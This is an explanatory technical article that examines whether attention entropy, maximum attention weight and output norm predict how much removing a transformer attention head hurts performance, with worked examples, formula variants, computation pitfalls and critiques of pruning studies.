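# Attention entropy, confidence and output norm as proxies for the importance of attention heads

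## What is a head's importance, and why estimate it from its attention or its output?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), represents each token as a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and then predicts the next token. Each layer typically contains a dozen or more attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads in total, and Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 1,024.

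People who want to explain, shrink or edit a model need to know which heads matter. The direct way to measure a head's importance is ablation, which means removing the head and measuring how much worse the model performs. Three quicker scores require no removal. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, confidence is the size of its largest attention weight, and output norm is the length of the vector it produces. All three describe a head's activity while the model runs normally, but the model may perform just as well without a very active head.

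### One head, step by step

At every token position, the model keeps a running vector that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer consists of a set of heads followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Both the heads and the feed-forward network take their input from the stream and add their results back to it, so a head's contribution stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

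Take one head at position $i$. Learned matrices turn the stream's vector at that position into a query $q_i$, and turn the vector at each visible position $j$ into a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. In a model that generates text, the visible positions are $i$ itself and those before it. The match between query and key determines the attention weight:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

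Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The division makes the weights sum to 1 over $j$, so a head with nothing useful to fetch must still put its attention somewhere. The full table of weights on one input is the head's attention pattern. The head output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Suppose a head at the third token gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three tokens so far, and their value vectors are (4, 0), (0, 5) and (10, 0). The head output is (3.8, 1.0), with a length of about 3.9. If the first token's value vector were (0, 0) instead, the weights, entropy and confidence would stay the same, but the head output would be (1.0, 1.0), with a length of about 1.4.

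One step remains. The head output is short, often 64 or 128 numbers, and the residual stream is much wider. An output matrix converts one into the other:

$$o_i = z_i W_O$$

$W_O$ is this head's slice of the layer's output projection, and $o_i$ is the written output, the vector that the head adds to the stream. Most software joins the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is mathematically the same as giving each head its own slice and adding up the results. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) caution in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* that two large written outputs can cancel each other, because the layer sums its heads before anything reaches the stream.

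### Importance as the effect of removal

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the importance of a component as a gap in performance. For a head $h$ in a model $M$,

$$\Delta_h = P(M_{\setminus h}) - P(M)$$

where $M_{\setminus h}$ is the model with the head disabled and $P$ is the average loss on some task. This gap is the ablation effect. Other researchers replace loss with a measure of their own. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, use the drop in accuracy. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, prefers the drop in the log-probability of the right answer, which still moves when accuracy is stuck near 0 or 100%.

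Disabling a head means putting something else in place of its output.

- **Zero ablation** inserts a vector of zeros. This deletes the part of the output that varies with the input and also any part that is the same on every input. Later layers may rely on that constant part, and the model never encountered an exact zero there in training.
- **Mean ablation** inserts the head's average output over a dataset. The constant part survives, and only the response to the particular input disappears. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) treats zero ablation as the more aggressive choice, since zeroing even an irrelevant head can push later components that do matter into unfamiliar states.
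- **Resample ablation** inserts the output that the same head produced on another input, which the experimenter draws at random. Later layers then receive a realistic vector, though one that may carry false information about the text.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that ablating a head does damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the head supplied, and spoofing is the harm the replacement does by giving later layers misleading input. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must predict who received an object. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage that zeros did, so most of the damage from zero ablation on that task was spoofing.

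The choice of ablation method also changes how the heads rank. Li and Janson used a reference ablation that replaces a component's output with its output on a near-identical sentence containing different names. The ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of 0.590 with this reference, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.828 for resample ablation. These figures come from one small model and one task, but they show that a head's importance depends on how it is removed. A proxy that predicts importance well under zero ablation may therefore predict it less well under mean ablation.

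An ablation effect can also be negative, meaning that removing the head improves performance. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed about five to ten "reasoning heads", identified by tracing the model's internal computations, in two models trained to reason at length. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the smaller model's score fell from 30.0 to 26.6, but the larger model's rose from 40.0 to 53.3. Entropy, confidence and output norm are never negative, so none of them can show that removing a head helps.

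A head's importance also depends on the input. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, examined head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B. On Wikipedia text, the head attended to the first token, and zeroing it barely changed the loss. On computer code from GitHub, it attended to other tokens, and zeroing it made the model clearly worse. An average over both kinds of text would give this head a moderate importance that fits neither case.

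Removing heads one at a time can also miss important heads, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in their review of the method in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. If two heads do the same job, removing either one does little harm, so both look unimportant even though removing both may do serious harm.

### Why a proxy is attractive

Ablating each head in turn in a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads takes $L \times H$ runs, each over a whole evaluation set. This is practical for GPT-2 small. Huang ran a full set of experiments on its 144 heads in 199 seconds on one Apple processor. Llama-3.1-8B needs 1,024 runs, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B needs 1,920. If each run uses 100 mathematics problems, the sample size Bair and colleagues used to locate mathematics heads, a sweep of Llama-3.1-8B produces 102,400 worked answers. A greedy search that removes the worst head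 after each sweep until it has removed five takes about 5,100 runs on the same model, and testing every pair of heads would take more than half a million.

Gradients can be used to estimate the importance of all heads at once. The score in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) multiplies a head's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, and takes the absolute value. This estimates how much the loss would change if the head's output shrank. Computing the score requires a backward pass and a loss, which for most tasks means having correct answers. The absolute value also hides the product's sign. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) notes that the product is negative on some examples, so masking the head could lower the loss.

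Entropy, confidence and output norm can be computed for every head during the model's ordinary forward pass, without gradients or labels. They can also track how a head changes from one input to the next, which matters for heads like the one that Guo and colleagues found. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use this to choose a new set of heads to zero on every forward pass.

### The intuition behind each score, and the gap it leaves

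Low entropy can suggest that a head is important, because a head that gives nearly all its weight to one or two tokens out of a thousand has apparently selected the relevant ones, whereas a head that spreads its weight evenly averages over them all. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) describes entropy as a proxy for a head's "focus", but objects that it ignores gradients, and so does not measure whether the loss responds to the head at all. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues instead use low entropy as a possible sign that a head is inactive, because many heads concentrate on an attention sink, a token such as the first one or a delimiter that draws attention without being relevant to the content. They decided against treating high entropy as a sign of inactivity because heads in early layers tend to have diffuse attention and early layers tend to be important.

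Confidence rests on a simpler version of the same idea, that one large weight suggests one definite choice. It also has the same weakness, since a weight of 0.95 gives the same confidence whether it falls on the word that answers a question or on the opening token. Both scores depend only on the attention weights, but the value vectors can change the head output while every weight stays fixed, as in the worked example above.

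Output norm takes the value vectors into account. A large output vector changes the residual stream more than a small one, so a head that adds almost nothing should be safe to zero. But the norm doesn't measure direction. A large output may point in a direction that no later layer responds to, or another head may cancel it. It may also be nearly the same on every input, in which case mean ablation will change little.

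*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports a small test of this gap in a two-class detection task. For correct positive and correct negative decisions separately, the experimenters removed the six heads with the largest contributions, then the six whose output pointed most strongly along the decision, then the six that ranked highest on a combination of the two. The F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy, fell by 0.007, 0.009 and 0.014 respectively in the positive group, and by 0.009, 0.015 and 0.009 in the negative group. Removing the heads with the largest contributions did not lower F1 the most in either group, but the differences are so small that the result is only suggestive.

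### What "predicts the ablation effect" can mean

Papers that call a score a good predictor of importance do not all run the same test. In principle, the most demanding test is rank correlation, which compares the order of all heads by score with their order by ablation effect. Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If focused (low-entropy) heads matter more, $\rho$ between entropy and ablation effect should be negative. Noise in the ablations need not hide a real relationship. When Huang measured the 144 effects on two separate halves of a dataset, the two rankings correlated at 0.974.

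Rank correlation, however, gives heads that hardly matter the same weight as those that do. In Huang's experiment, removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average for randomly drawn heads was 0.029. A score could achieve a high rank correlation by ordering the many unimportant heads well, yet still misplace the few important ones.

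Researchers who care about those few compare the top of each list instead. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), which studies heads that fetch evidence from text and images, reports both $\rho$ over all heads and the overlap between the top-ranked sets, and compares that overlap with the amount expected by chance. This comparison is needed because the chance overlap varies greatly with the size of the model and of the list. For example, two random sets of five from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share 0.02 heads on average.

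A pruning curve tests the score by plotting performance as heads are removed in the order the score gives. If the score is good, performance falls faster than under random removal when the supposedly important heads are removed first, and more slowly when the supposedly idle ones are. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) plots such curves using zero ablation and compares them with curves for five random orderings.

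The random orderings in that experiment did not match the scored ones layer by layer, which can greatly distort the comparison. Bair and colleagues found that removing a single head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance by 81.3 percentage points on mathematics and 37.9 on general benchmarks. Removing a random set that includes this head will badly damage performance, and almost any score that avoids the early layers will then look good by comparison. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* guards against this in its ablations by drawing the same number of random heads from each layer.

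Plausible importance scores can fail ablation tests. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) compared several ways of finding the heads Qwen3-8B uses to retrieve an answer from a long text. The intact model scored 0.401 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answer. Mean-ablating the five heads ranked highest by their contribution to the output lowered this to 0.321. Removing the top five under one version of an older score, based on matching tokens, raised it to 0.428.

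A score can also do well on one test and poorly on another. Bair and colleagues built a substitute for the full sweep that needs fewer runs. It removes random groups of heads and infers each head's share of the damage by regression. With 100 runs instead of 1,024, it picked five heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 points. Removing the full sweep's top five lowered it by 47.9 points. The substitute's picks were nearly as damaging to remove, even though on average it recovered only a third of the sweep's top five. This is because two heads account for about 35 points of the loss, and the other three heads on either list make little difference.

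## How are the three scores computed, and when do they disagree?

The outcome of any such test depends on the exact formula behind a score, and papers often use one name for several formulas. In their basic form, the three scores are averages over the $N$ queries of a text:

$$\text{entropy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H_i, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j a_{ij}, \qquad \text{output norm} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert z_i \rVert$$

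Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one token gets all the attention and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ visible tokens get equal shares. Researchers then average each score over many texts.

### Four heads worked by hand

Suppose a query can attend to four tokens: the BOS marker, which many models use at the start of a text, and three words, A, B and C. Their value vectors are (0.1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The BOS vector is short, which is usual for value vectors at attention sinks. The first three heads below use these vectors. The fourth has the same vector for BOS but (1, 0) for all three words.

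| Head | Weights on BOS, A, B, C | Entropy | Confidence | Head output | Output norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked on A | 0.02, 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.293 | 0.94 | (0.922, 0.02) | 0.922 |
| Peaked on BOS | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.293 | 0.94 | (0.094, 0.02) | 0.096 |
| Uniform, words differ | 0.25 each | 1.386 | 0.25 | (0.025, 0.25) | 0.251 |
| Uniform, words agree | 0.25 each | 1.386 | 0.25 | (0.775, 0) | 0.775 |

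For the head peaked on A, the large weight contributes $-0.94 \log 0.94 = 0.0582$ to the entropy and each of the three small weights contributes 0.0782, for a total of 0.293. The first entry of the head's output is 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.94 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.922, and the second is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02.

The head peaked on BOS has the same weights as the other peaked head, with two of them swapped, so its entropy and confidence are the same, but its output norm is only about a tenth as large. The two uniform heads have identical weights, but in one the contributions of A and C cancel, while in the other the contributions of all three words point in the same direction, which makes the norm three times as large. The head peaked on BOS ties for the most focused of the four by entropy or confidence but has the smallest output norm.

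Entropy and confidence don't depend on which token a head attends to, or on what that token's value vector holds. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured how much these vectors vary in BERT, a Google model from 2018 that reads a whole text at once. They took the length of each token's vector after the value and output matrices are applied, but before the attention weight scales it. Within a head, this length typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times its average. For ordinary tokens, it was almost uncorrelated with the attention weight ($\rho = -0.06$). For the separators that mark the end of each passage, the correlation was −0.69, so separators that drew more attention tended to supply shorter vectors.

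The scores also pick out different heads in practice. Using 100 web texts, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used each of twelve scores to select about a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B as possibly inactive. The twelve included low entropy, small output norm and heavy attention to the first token. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either, which would be about 0.05 for random selections of this size. The largest overlap was 0.58, between two versions of output norm, one from the last token only and one averaged over all tokens.

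### Variants of entropy and confidence

Raw entropy grows with the length of the text. Uniform attention has an entropy of 1.39 over 4 tokens and 6.91 over 1,000, so a head may look more spread out only because it had more tokens to attend to. The usual correction divides $H_i$ by $\log n$, which puts the score between 0 and 1. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction to compare two datasets in a transformer built for tables, because each query could see 4 items in one dataset and 35 in the other, so the maximum entropies differed by a factor of about 2.6. Papers should state what $n$ includes. For example, *Counting on Thinking* (2026) counts every visible token, including the query's own.

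In a model that generates text, $n$ grows with position, so each query's entropy must be divided by its own $\log n$. A head with uniform attention on a 1,000-token text has an average raw entropy of 5.91. Dividing that average by $\log 1000$ gives 0.86, although the attention is as spread out as it can be. Dividing each query's entropy before averaging gives the correct value of 1. The first query must be left out because it attends only to itself, which makes the division 0/0.

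*Entropy Meets Importance* divides each head's entropy by the logarithm of the full text length, which is correct for BERT, where every query can attend to the whole text. It then rescales the results so that the lowest-entropy head gets 0 and the highest gets 1, and subtracts each from 1, so that lower entropy gives a higher score. The final importance score is a weighted sum of this number and a gradient-based score. Because the rescaling depends on the two most extreme heads, scores from different models are not comparable.

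*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the Rényi entropy of order 2, $-\log \sum_j a_{ij}^2$, which gives small weights less influence than Shannon entropy does. For the two peaked heads in the table, the Rényi entropy is 0.122 and the Shannon entropy is 0.293. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, compute $1/\sum_j a_{ij}^2$ from the same sum. This can be read as the effective number of tokens a query attends to. It is 1.13 for the peaked heads and 4 for the uniform ones.

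Confidence measures only the largest attention weight. A head that splits its attention evenly between two tokens and a head that gives half to one token and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others both have a confidence of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 4.15. Confidence also depends on text length, since it cannot fall below $1/n$. On a four-token text, even a uniform head averages 0.52, because the first query always has a confidence of 1 and the second at least 0.5.

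Confidence can change greatly depending on whether special tokens are counted. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of translation models, defines confidence as the average largest weight excluding the end-of-sentence symbol, on the grounds that it is not a real token. Excluding BOS in the same way would leave the confidence of the head peaked on A at 0.94 but lower that of the head peaked on BOS from 0.94 to 0.02. This corrects much of the score's failure to distinguish attention to sinks from attention to other tokens, provided the researcher knows which tokens act as sinks in the model.

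Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 creates another problem. The head peaked on BOS gives the three words only 6% of its attention, split equally. After rescaling, each word would get a third and the head's entropy would be 1.10, the maximum for three tokens, so the most focused head would be scored as the most spread out. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) uses such rescaled weights over image patches. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also tries two rescaled versions, one with only the $k$ largest weights and one with only the first 256 visible positions. Neither would remove a strong sink at the first token, because both include that token.

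### Variants of output norm

Output norm can mean the length of the head output $z_i$ or of the written output $z_i W_O$. The two did about equally well in ablation tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, but the length of $z_i$ can change without affecting the model's behavior. For example, doubling every entry of a head's value matrix and halving every entry of its output matrix would double $\lVert z_i \rVert$ but leave $\lVert z_i W_O \rVert$ and the model's behavior unchanged.

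Value biases cause a similar ambiguity. In some models, each head adds a fixed vector to every value vector. Since the attention weights sum to 1, this adds the same vector to the head's output at every position. A bias of (1, 0) would raise the output norm of the head peaked on BOS from 0.096 to 1.094 without making the head respond more to the text. By default, the *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module of TransformerLens, a library for examining transformers, moves these biases out of the heads and into a single bias for the layer, so the same model can give different output norms in different libraries. An optional setting also rewrites the value and output matrices so that $z_i$ and $z_i W_O$ have the same length.

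*NIRVANA* (2025), a method for shrinking language models, sums the squared norm of a head's output over all tokens. The sum grows with the length of the text, so heads can be compared only on the same texts. Compared with averaging the norms, squaring also favors heads with rare but large outputs. Over 100 tokens, a head that outputs a vector of norm 10 once and zero elsewhere has an average norm of 0.1, while a head that outputs a vector of norm 1 at every token has an average norm of 1. Both have a sum of squares of 100.

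The layer-relative score divides a head's output norm by the average for its layer. If the four heads in the table made up one layer, the average would be 0.511 and their layer-relative scores would be 1.80, 0.19, 0.49 and 1.52. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues introduced this step because typical vector lengths differ greatly between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, an average value-vector length of 1.0 would be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last. The division keeps the order of heads within a layer but can change it across layers. It also hides differences between layers, because the scores in every layer average 1, even when all the heads in a layer have small output norms.

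### Errors in the computation

The scores can change if attention patterns or outputs are averaged before scoring. Suppose a head produces the first pattern in the table on one text and the second on another. Its entropy is 0.293 both times, so its average entropy is 0.293. Averaging the two patterns first gives weights of 0.48, 0.48, 0.02 and 0.02, which have an entropy of 0.861. Gupta and colleagues warn against averaging first. Entropy is concave, so by Jensen's inequality this can overstate it but never understate it. Confidence falls instead, from 0.94 to 0.48. Output norm can also shrink if the vectors are averaged before their length is measured. For example, outputs of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) average to zero, though each has a length of 1. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the weights of all heads in a layer before computing entropy, so its figures describe layers and can't be used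 to rank heads.

Another error comes from weights of exactly 0. They should contribute nothing to entropy, but a computer evaluates 0 × log 0 as "not a number", and one such entry spoils the whole average. *Greedy-Gnorm* attributes the problem to long texts, where many weights are so small that they round to 0. In a model that generates text it can arise at any length, because the attention pattern contains an exact 0 for every token that comes after the query. The usual remedy is a small constant $\varepsilon$, in one of two places:

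$$B = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log(a_{ij} + \varepsilon), \qquad C = -\sum_j (a_{ij} + \varepsilon) \log(a_{ij} + \varepsilon)$$

*Greedy-Gnorm* uses $C$, arguing that it leaves the ranking of heads unchanged if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. How small $\varepsilon$ must be depends on how close the heads' entropies are and on the length of the text, since $C$ adds about $-\varepsilon \log \varepsilon$ for every token with zero weight. If a head gives all its attention to one of 10,000 tokens and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-6}$, the true entropy is 0 and $B$ is 0 to five decimal places, but $C$ is 0.138, almost half the entropy of the peaked heads in the table. *Greedy-Gnorm* leaves open whether $B$ preserves the ranking, but it does for a small enough $\varepsilon$, because $B$ is always within $n\varepsilon$ of the true entropy.

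Gupta and colleagues use $B$ with an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-12}$. This works in 32-bit arithmetic, but the 16-bit format fp16 rounds $10^{-12}$ to 0, so the problem returns.

A different formula avoids the logarithm of a weight altogether. If $s_{ij}$ is the match between query and key before the softmax, and $Z_i$ is the sum of $\exp(s_{ij})$ over the visible tokens, then $\log a_{ij} = s_{ij} - \log Z_i$, and so

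$$H_i = \log Z_i - \sum_j a_{ij} s_{ij}$$

Volodichev and colleagues use this form inside FlashAttention, a fast attention routine that never stores the full attention pattern. This matters for long texts, because the patterns for one layer of Qwen3-8B would take 64 GiB at 32,000 tokens. The same FlashAttention pass also gives the largest weight. Collecting these and several other statistics for every head, on the tokens of a response, added 16% to the model's running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000.

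Their method was also more accurate. Its average error in entropy was at most 0.0000035, compared with up to 0.016 when they first stored the weights in a 16-bit format. But even the ranking of heads from the stored weights had a correlation of at least 0.998 with the high-precision ranking, so rounding is a minor problem for anyone who only wants to rank heads.

Padding can cause larger errors. Software that processes several texts together adds padding tokens to the shorter ones to make their lengths equal. The calculation must ignore these tokens both as targets of attention and as queries in the average. If padded positions produce zero outputs, a 50-token text padded to 100 tokens gets half its true output norm. The sample code from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues averages over every position, and they warn that benchmark runs need extra steps to exclude padding. Padding on the left also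 moves the first real token away from position 0, so a sink score computed at position 0 measures attention to the wrong token.

Researchers must also choose which queries to include in the score. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried the output norm at the last token alone because multiple-choice benchmarks take the model's answer from that position. *Integral Transformer* (2025) measures entropy there because the last token can attend to the most other tokens. A last-token score suits an ablation test that also measures only the final prediction, but it uses only one query per text. It can also miss a head that moves information to an earlier token, where later heads read it.

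### Models with a built-in sink

Some newer models have a sink built into the softmax. In GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, each head has a learned number that competes with the tokens for attention. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards the share that goes to this number and does not rescale the rest, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying the ordinary weights by a single factor:

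$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = g_i\, a_{ij}, \qquad g_i = \frac{Z_i}{Z_i + e^{b}}$$

Here $b$ is the learned number. The tokens keep their ranking, and only the total changes.

Entropy and confidence now depend on how the sink is treated. Suppose the head peaked on A has a factor of 0.1, so that 90% of its attention goes to the built-in sink. Rescaling the token weights to sum to 1 gives an entropy of 0.293 and a confidence of 0.94, the same as with no sink. Counting the sink as a fifth token gives 0.354 and 0.90. Leaving out the sink without rescaling the token weights gives 0.260 and 0.094. The output norm is 0.092 under all three conventions, because the factor has already scaled the head's output vector.

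## Do heads with peaked attention matter more when removed?

Researchers disagree about whether heads with low entropy are more or less important. *Entropy Meets Importance* treats low entropy as a sign of importance, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues treat it as a possible sign of inactivity. Each view may be right about some heads, since a peaked head may attend mostly to a useful token or to an attention sink.

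Whether peaked heads matter more on average therefore depends on what share of them are useful. Suppose that half of a model's peaked heads select a useful token, and that removing one of these raises the loss by 0.02, while removing one of the others changes nothing. The average effect of removing a peaked head is then 0.01. Peaked heads matter more than diffuse ones if the average for diffuse heads is 0.005, and less if it is 0.015. If only a fifth of the peaked heads were useful, their average would be 0.004, and they would matter less in both cases. The answer may differ between models, so an experiment on one kind of model is weak evidence about another.

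### Confidence and relevance in translation models

*Greedy-Gnorm* cites *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* for the assumption that heads with peaked attention are more important. That 2019 study examined transformers that translate English into Russian, German or French. It focused mainly on the 48 heads in the encoder, which reads the English sentence, rather than those in the decoder, which writes the translation.

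They expected confident heads to be important, and checked this by comparing each head's confidence with its relevance, as measured by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the score the model gives its top-ranked output word and passes it backward through the network. At each step, it divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. A head's relevance is the share that reaches its output.

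In every layer, a few heads had much higher relevance than the rest. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* describes the agreement between relevance and confidence in the English–Russian model as reasonable, based on two plots rather than a correlation coefficient. Many of the heads that scored high on both measures were positional, meaning that their largest weight fell on the same relative position (either the previous token or the next one) at least 90% of the time.

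The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, whose largest weight was low on average. This head tends to attend to the rarest words in a sentence. Every translation model in the study had such a head, and in each model it was far more relevant than any other head in the first layer. In a model trained on film and television subtitles, it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common tokens. Confidence doesn't capture this kind of selectivity, because a head can consistently favor certain tokens without giving any of them much of its attention.

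Relevance also differs from the ablation effect. It divides up the credit for the intact model's output, so it doesn't show whether other heads would make up for a missing one. It may even favor peaked heads for a reason that has little to do with their usefulness, since their output vectors are often longer and longer vectors tend to receive more of the credit. The agreement also holds only for this study's version of confidence, which leaves out the end-of-sentence symbol.

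The researchers also removed heads, but together rather than one at a time. They multiplied the output of each encoder head by a learned gate, added a penalty for every open gate, and continued training until almost every gate was fully open or fully closed. With 38 of the 48 encoder heads removed, the English–Russian model lost only 0.15 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The last heads to be removed included positional heads and syntactic ones, which link words such as a verb and its object.

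This is some evidence that peaked heads matter more, since the positional heads were also among the most confident. But a model with 17 encoder heads left still had a head for every role the researchers had identified, including attention to rare words, so a head's low confidence did not mean that the model could do without its role. The encoder also kept training as heads were removed, which let the remaining heads take over lost functions. Some positional heads, for instance, began to track syntax. The gates therefore show which heads a model keeps when it has time to adapt, whereas ablation measures the damage from removing a head before the model can adapt.

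### Removing heads in order of entropy

A more direct test is to remove heads in order of entropy, without further training, and measure how accuracy falls. *Greedy-Gnorm* reports such tests on four models that read a whole text at once. BERT classified the sentiment of financial texts, ALBERT judged whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa classified the sentiment of tweets, and XLM-RoBERTa identified languages. The researchers computed each head's entropy once, on the intact model, then removed heads in order of entropy in one test and in the reverse order in another.

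The paper's own method scored each head by multiplying the sizes of three gradients, one each for the weights that produce the head's queries, keys and values. It removed the lowest-scoring head, rescored the others, and repeated. In all four models, this kept accuracy higher than removing heads in order of entropy did. The gap was most notable in BERT, where the gradient method removed 117 of the 144 heads, a count inferred from the parameter counts, while accuracy fell from 96.82% to 90.08%.

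The researchers also reversed the orders, removing the supposedly important heads first. Accuracy collapsed soon after they began removing the heads with the largest gradient scores. It fell more slowly and erratically when they ranked heads by entropy, which suggests that entropy separates important heads from unimportant ones less cleanly than gradient scores do.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this difference comes from entropy itself. The gradient method used a different signal, but it also updated its scores after every removal, which the entropy method didn't do. Separating the effects of the signal and the updating would take a run that recomputes entropy after each removal and another that computes the gradients only once.

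Updating scores after each removal probably matters less for entropy than for gradient-based scores. Removing a head can change attention patterns only in later layers, because only those layers receive different input. Gradients also depend on later computation, so a removal can change them in every layer. In *Greedy-Gnorm*, removing one head of BERT changed the query gradients in that head's layer and in others.

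*Greedy-Gnorm* is also unclear about which heads the entropy order removed first. In its introduction, it presents low-entropy heads as the important ones, which implies removing high-entropy heads first. But in describing the experiments, it calls high-entropy heads the most informative and says the reversed order removed them first, so the normal order would have started with the peaked heads. The gradient method did better than either order, so this doesn't affect the main result, but we can't tell from the experiment whether peaked or diffuse heads matter more.

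### A comparison with random removal

*Entropy Meets Importance* compares removing heads in order of entropy with removing them at random. The researchers took versions of BERT that others had trained for eight language tasks, such as judging grammar and spotting paraphrases, and removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the heads. The gradient score here is the output-times-gradient score from the first section. The table gives averages over the eight tasks, and the intact models averaged 86.80.

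| Heads removed | Random | Entropy only | Gradient only | Gradient and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.01 | 86.42 | 86.50 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 73.64 | 84.47 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 66.44 | 79.50 | 81.43 |

On average, the entropy order was slightly better than the random order at 10%, but 5.95 points worse at 30% and 3.38 points worse at 50%. Results varied widely between tasks. At 50%, the entropy order beat the random one on five of the eight tasks, but the other three lowered its average. It fell short by 18.03 points on a paraphrase task and 16.40 points on a sentence-similarity task. The third was CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences. The entropy order scored 50.00 on CoLA at both 30% and 50%, which suggests that the pruned model was giving nearly every sentence the same answer.

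If removing heads in a given order does worse than removing them at random, the heads removed first may be unusually important. But *Entropy Meets Importance* is inconsistent about which heads its entropy-only method removes first. It describes the method as removing low-entropy heads first. However, the score it gives for the method is 1 minus entropy, and its general rule is to remove the lowest-scoring heads first, which would mean that high-entropy heads went first.

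An appendix adds to the confusion by printing the combined score without the "1 minus", which would protect high-entropy heads, while the accompanying text still says the score protects low-entropy ones. This version of the paper came without code, so the order remains unresolved.

If the entropy-only test removed peaked heads first, losing them did more damage than losing random heads, which supports the view that peaked heads matter more. It would also mean that the test removed the heads the combined method tries to protect, and that nobody tested the more promising order, removing diffuse heads first. If the test removed diffuse heads first, then diffuse heads mattered more in these models, which contradicts the idea behind the combined method.

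Another possibility is that the two groups matter equally. Entropy tends to differ between layers, so removing heads in order of entropy can take most of the heads from a few layers, whereas random removal spreads the losses over all twelve. If concentrated losses do more harm, removing heads from either end of the entropy ranking could be worse than removing them at random.

Another result in the same study makes this more plausible. Removing the heads with the smallest weights first gave averages of 72.36, 66.88 and 63.24. At every level, this was worse than removing heads at random, even though there is little reason to think heads with small weights are important. A better test would remove heads in both entropy orders and compare the results with removing random sets matched layer by layer.

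The gradient results help with the question that *Greedy-Gnorm* left open. *Entropy Meets Importance* computed gradient scores on the intact model and did not update them after each removal, yet they still beat entropy by 10.83 points at 30% and 13.06 points at 50%. This suggests that gradients are the better signal even without updating, provided the entropy-only method removed diffuse heads first. If it removed peaked heads first, the comparison is not a fair test of entropy.

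### A mathematical argument for keeping peaked heads

*Entropy Meets Importance* also gives a theoretical reason to remove diffuse heads first. The argument concerns the generalization gap, the difference between a model's loss on new data and on the training data. A model has a small gap if changing one training example would barely change its predictions.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the attention weights that a head would give to $n$ tokens before and after such a change. The two sets of weights must be similar if both are nearly uniform, as this inequality shows:

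$$\Big(\sum_j |p_j - q_j|\Big)^2 \le 4\big[(\log n - H(p)) + (\log n - H(q))\big]$$

$H$ is the entropy, so each term in round brackets is how far a head's entropy is below the maximum. For a uniform head, both terms are zero, so the weights can't differ. A peaked head has large terms, so its attention could switch completely from one token to another. In the argument, adding up these possible changes over the removed heads gives an upper limit on the generalization gap. This limit is lowest when those heads are diffuse.

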